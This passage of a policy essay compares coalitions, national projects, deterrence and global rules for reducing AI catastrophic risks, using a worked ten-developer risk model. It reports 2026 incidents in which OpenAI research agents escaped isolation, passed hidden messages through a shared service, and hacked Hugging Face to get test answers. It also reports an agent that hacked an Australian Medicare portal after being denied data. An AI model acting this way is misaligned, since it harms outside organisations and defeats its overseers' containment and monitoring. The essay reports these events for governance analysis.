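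Rivals can check each other without an international agency. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. But other countries had to rely on what the two superpowers told them. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. No neutral inspector had the authority to settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

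Two-power talks on AI safety, the global step in Amodei's plan, would give other governments no say over the thresholds, including those that signed the September call for an international institution, although an accident could harm them just as badly. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals. The channel agreed in September runs only between Washington and Beijing, so the same agent could trigger a warning if it broke into a Chinese portal but not an Australian one. Brookings lists extending the talks to other countries among the questions the two governments still have to address.

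## Which catastrophic risks the alternatives can reach

Whether an arrangement can reduce a danger depends on who could cause it. The governments of the United States and China could do a great deal to prevent a war between them. But anyone who has an AI model could use it to help design a pathogen, and an agreement between two governments, or even ten, may not reach that person.

### Hirshleifer's island

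The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this problem in 1983 with an invented island called Anarchia. The island is round and low, and divided into slices that run down to the sea. Each resident owns one slice and decides how high to build the dike on its shore. A flood comes in over the lowest dike and covers the whole island, so everyone's safety depends on the resident who builds least. Other kinds of protection depend on everyone's combined effort, or only on the best single effort, as in shooting down one incoming missile.

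Scott Barrett applied these categories to world problems in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on total effort and deflecting an asteroid on the best effort, but eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link. As long as smallpox survived in one country, it could return to the others. The World Health Organization led the eradication campaign, with support from both superpowers, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. A global institution had succeeded on a weakest-link problem, but the weakest links were mostly poor countries that wanted to be rid of the disease and lacked money and staff. A careless AI developer is more likely to be rich and to neglect safety because it wants to beat its competitors.

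### Ten developers

Suppose ten companies around the world develop frontier AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. (All figures are invented.) If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Governments could try three arrangements:

- A strict club covers eight developers and cuts their risk to 0.1% each. The other two stay at 1%. This leaves 1 − (0.999⁸ × 0.99²), or about 2.8%.
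- A weak global rule covers all ten but cuts their risk only to 0.5% each. This leaves 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%.
- A strict club covers only four developers. This leaves 1 − (0.999⁴ × 0.99⁶), or about 6.2%.

A club needs at least six members to beat the global rule, so the club of eight beats it and the club of four does not. A coalition of democracies would include the American companies but not the 13 leading Chinese laboratories that Anthropic counted. If all 13 could cause a catastrophe, a real coalition would resemble the club of four. If only the few most advanced laboratories could, it would be closer to the club of eight.

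The results depend most on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose instead that all ten companies use similar training methods, so that in some years models are harder for everyone to control. A company fails when that year's difficulty exceeds its precautions. Whenever a careful company fails, every less careful one fails too, so the chance of a catastrophe equals the risk of the least careful company, as on Hirshleifer's island. That chance is 1% without any rules. The club of eight leaves it at 1% because the two outsiders haven't changed, while the global rule halves it. Real developers probably fall between these two cases.

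The example also assumes that nobody races. If the club's members slowed down and the two outsiders hurried to overtake them, the outsiders' risk could rise. If it reached 2.1% each, the club of eight would be no better than the global rule. The estimate for the global rule similarly assumes that all ten companies obey. If two ignored it, a 5.8% risk would remain.

Developers are also unlikely to be equally careless. Suppose the two outsiders have a risk of 4% each and the other eight 0.25% each. The total risk is about the same as before, 9.7%, but the club of eight now cuts it only to 8.6% because its members were already fairly safe. A global rule that halved every company's risk would cut the total to 4.9%.

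The club of four has an advantage if it can start sooner than the global rule. If the club started after one year and the global rule after four, the chance of a catastrophe over the first five years would be about 30% with the club and 36% with the global rule.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The example assumes that joining a club cuts a developer's risk tenfold. No strict club exists yet, but two incidents in 2026 show how well the mostly voluntary oversight in the United States and its allies worked.

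In May and June, OpenAI was training research models it did not plan to release. It meant to isolate many of the agents, but they found ways to leave each other messages in a shared software service and to reach the internet through it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents overloaded the service on 4 July. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the evaluations resumed.

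By 8 July the agents were communicating again. They were taking a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for answers on other companies' systems, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI did not investigate until 19 July, when an alert flagged unusual activity in its own network. It linked the attack to its agents the next day, notified Hugging Face, and told the public on 21 July. The White House was monitoring the incident on 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). OpenAI isolated the model most responsible. It also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and asked two research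 groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026).

Testing models before release, the core of Amodei's June proposal, would not have prevented this, because OpenAI never intended to release the model. With access to the logs, the embedded evaluators he proposed in September might have connected what one team saw in May with the alarm in June. But OpenAI's own staff had that access and did not make the connection in time.

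### The Australian portal

On 18 June, another OpenAI agent was researching Australian spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to show how slowly the news travelled:

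- OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and test runs.
- OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- Agency staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.
- The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

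Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that Australia might not have discovered it without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Australia belongs to Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Its signals intelligence agency learned of the breach on 15 September, and the published timeline shows no earlier warning from Washington. American agencies may not have known about it either.

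OpenAI has since become faster at reporting incidents, notifying New South Wales of a later one within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. It has also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about misbehaving agents and is spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for more cases. Over a year, that would come to about $180 million, roughly what the IAEA spends on verification worldwide. Government testing centres have much smaller budgets, so they would depend on companies to do such searches.

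Australia responded with national measures. On 10 November its government accepted all the recommendations of a review into the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report rogue behaviour immediately. But according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review only recommends that officials consider such rules, and it sets no start date.

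Companies did nearly all the detecting in both cases. That is a poor result for national and allied oversight, but a global body would not have found out any sooner without access to the companies' records.

### Engineered pathogens

Engineered pathogens are close to a pure weakest-link risk. If nine developers build models that refuse to help design a pathogen, and a tenth publishes the weights of one that will help, the refusals of the other nine protect nobody. Prevention depends on how many places the danger can come from. While only a few companies can build such a model, a few governments could protect everyone, even though the weakest-link problem seems to support the Toda Peace Institute's call for worldwide governance.

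A coalition could test its members' models for biological skills and keep the weights of dangerous ones private. But the British institute estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months. Unless developers outside the coalition did the same, it would gain roughly that much time to prepare vaccines and improve detection.

A national project would better protect its model weights from theft but would do nothing about open models from abroad. Deterrence would help least, since a terrorist group has no data centre to sabotage.

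A global rule could instead control how people make pathogens. Someone who designs one may still need to buy DNA from a supplier. Many suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but a refused buyer can try another supplier, so mandatory screening would work best if it covered all of them. Inspectors could check compliance by placing test orders, which would expose far fewer commercial secrets than the laboratory visits that the United States rejected in 2001. Most governments have little reason to want terrorists to get biological weapons, so even the least willing member might accept a fairly strict rule.

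### Cyberattack

Allies can do more about cyberattacks, because defenders can share a software fix as soon as one of them has it. The Five Eyes agencies have issued joint advice on AI-driven attacks, including patching faster and disconnecting systems that don't need to be online, according to Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn*. The advice is useful, but organisations don't have to follow it.

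Defenders also need good models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved malicious software. It then turned to GLM, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). A coalition could fix this by giving trusted defenders access to less restricted models. A national project could do the same for defenders in its own country, but it would also develop better tools for attack, and rivals would try to match them.

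Fear of retaliation may stop a state from attacking a power grid, but only if the victim can tell who attacked. Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken in when OpenAI told it. If those agents had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack.

A global rule could require developers to warn foreign victims, much as the Chernobyl convention requires governments to warn their neighbours. If OpenAI had faced a 48-hour deadline from the day it recorded the Australian breach, the warning would have arrived about four weeks earlier. Such a rule would reduce the damage from incidents that companies already know about, but it wouldn't make them look for others.

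### Loss of control

The ten-developer example fits loss of control best, because the danger comes from the developers themselves. A coalition could put evaluators inside its members' companies and make those companies slow down together. A national project would leave fewer developers to watch, but its secrecy would keep out researchers who might notice problems.

Fear of sabotage could discourage a reckless project, but only if rivals recognised it as reckless. Rivals relying on satellites could miss warning signs, such as OpenAI's agents leaving each other messages.

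Only a rule covering every capable developer would fully address a weakest-link risk. For now, an agreement between the United States and China could come close, because the two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. According to The Indian Express, Amodei would begin with required tests for powerful models and might later seek a "speed limit" on how fast AI helps to build its successors. To verify such a limit, each government would have to let the other see some of how its companies train models, which would also reveal how to train better ones. As cheaper methods spread, the agreement would need more members.

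### War between AI powers

A war can start between just two governments, so agreements between rivals can do the most here. The United States and China could put their November understanding on human control of military AI into writing, and use the incident channel to explain that an attack was an accident. Deterrence is riskier, because each side must be ready to sabotage the other in peacetime.

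A coalition can protect its members from attack, but it could also make Beijing feel encircled. A crash national project would frighten a rival more. Global institutions can do little directly, since the UN panel may not deal with military AI and the United States and China can both veto Security Council measures. Hürriyet Daily News lists hacking of infrastructure and bioweapons among the dangers that concern both powers, but calls military use a potential flashpoint between them.

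### AI-enabled tyranny

Tyranny could come from a foreign power that dominates others or from a country's own government, and measures against the first can increase the risk of the second. A national project might keep an authoritarian rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but it would give one government control of the most powerful AI. Deterrence can stop one state from dominating the rest, but it leaves every government free to use AI against its own people.

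A coalition could refuse to sell surveillance tools to repressive governments and make limits on AI-powered repression a condition of membership. The European Union's experience suggests that such conditions work best on countries that still want to join. Hungary met the EU's democratic standards before joining in 2004 but later weakened its courts, and the EU responded mainly by withholding billions of euros. Withholding chips would give a coalition similar leverage over its members, except the United States, which supplies most of the chips.

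A global rule would need the consent of the governments it was meant to restrain. The Human Rights Council's refusal to debate Xinjiang suggests they would vote against one, and a body strong enough to overrule them would raise fears of a world state. National courts, legislatures and voters have the most direct control over a government's use of AI, so domestic limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would probably do more than any of the international arrangements.

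The table gives the main step by which each arrangement could reduce each risk, and the most important limit on it.

| Risk | Allied coalition | National project | Deterrence or deals between rivals | Global rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Partly. Tests models and keeps dangerous weights private; outsiders can still publish theirs | A little. Guards weights against theft | Hardly. Terrorists have little to lose | Yes, if all DNA suppliers screen orders |
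| Cyberattack | Yes. Shares fixes, warnings and defensive models | Partly. Helps defenders at home but creates new tools for attack | Partly. Works on states if the victim can identify the attacker | Partly. Requires companies to warn foreign victims |
| Loss of control | Partly. Puts evaluators in members' companies; misses outsiders | Partly. Leaves fewer developers, but secrecy keeps out independent researchers | Yes, if the United States and China limit training and can check; sabotage alone does less | Yes in principle, but needs both powers and deep access |
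| War between AI powers | Mixed. Deters attack on members but may alarm rivals | Probably makes it worse | Yes. Written limits and an incident channel; threats of sabotage add danger | Hardly. The main powers have a veto |
| AI-enabled tyranny | Partly. Sets conditions for joining; weak against its largest member | Mixed. Guards against foreign domination but concentrates power at home | Partly. Limits domination from abroad only | Hardly. Repressive governments would help to write it |
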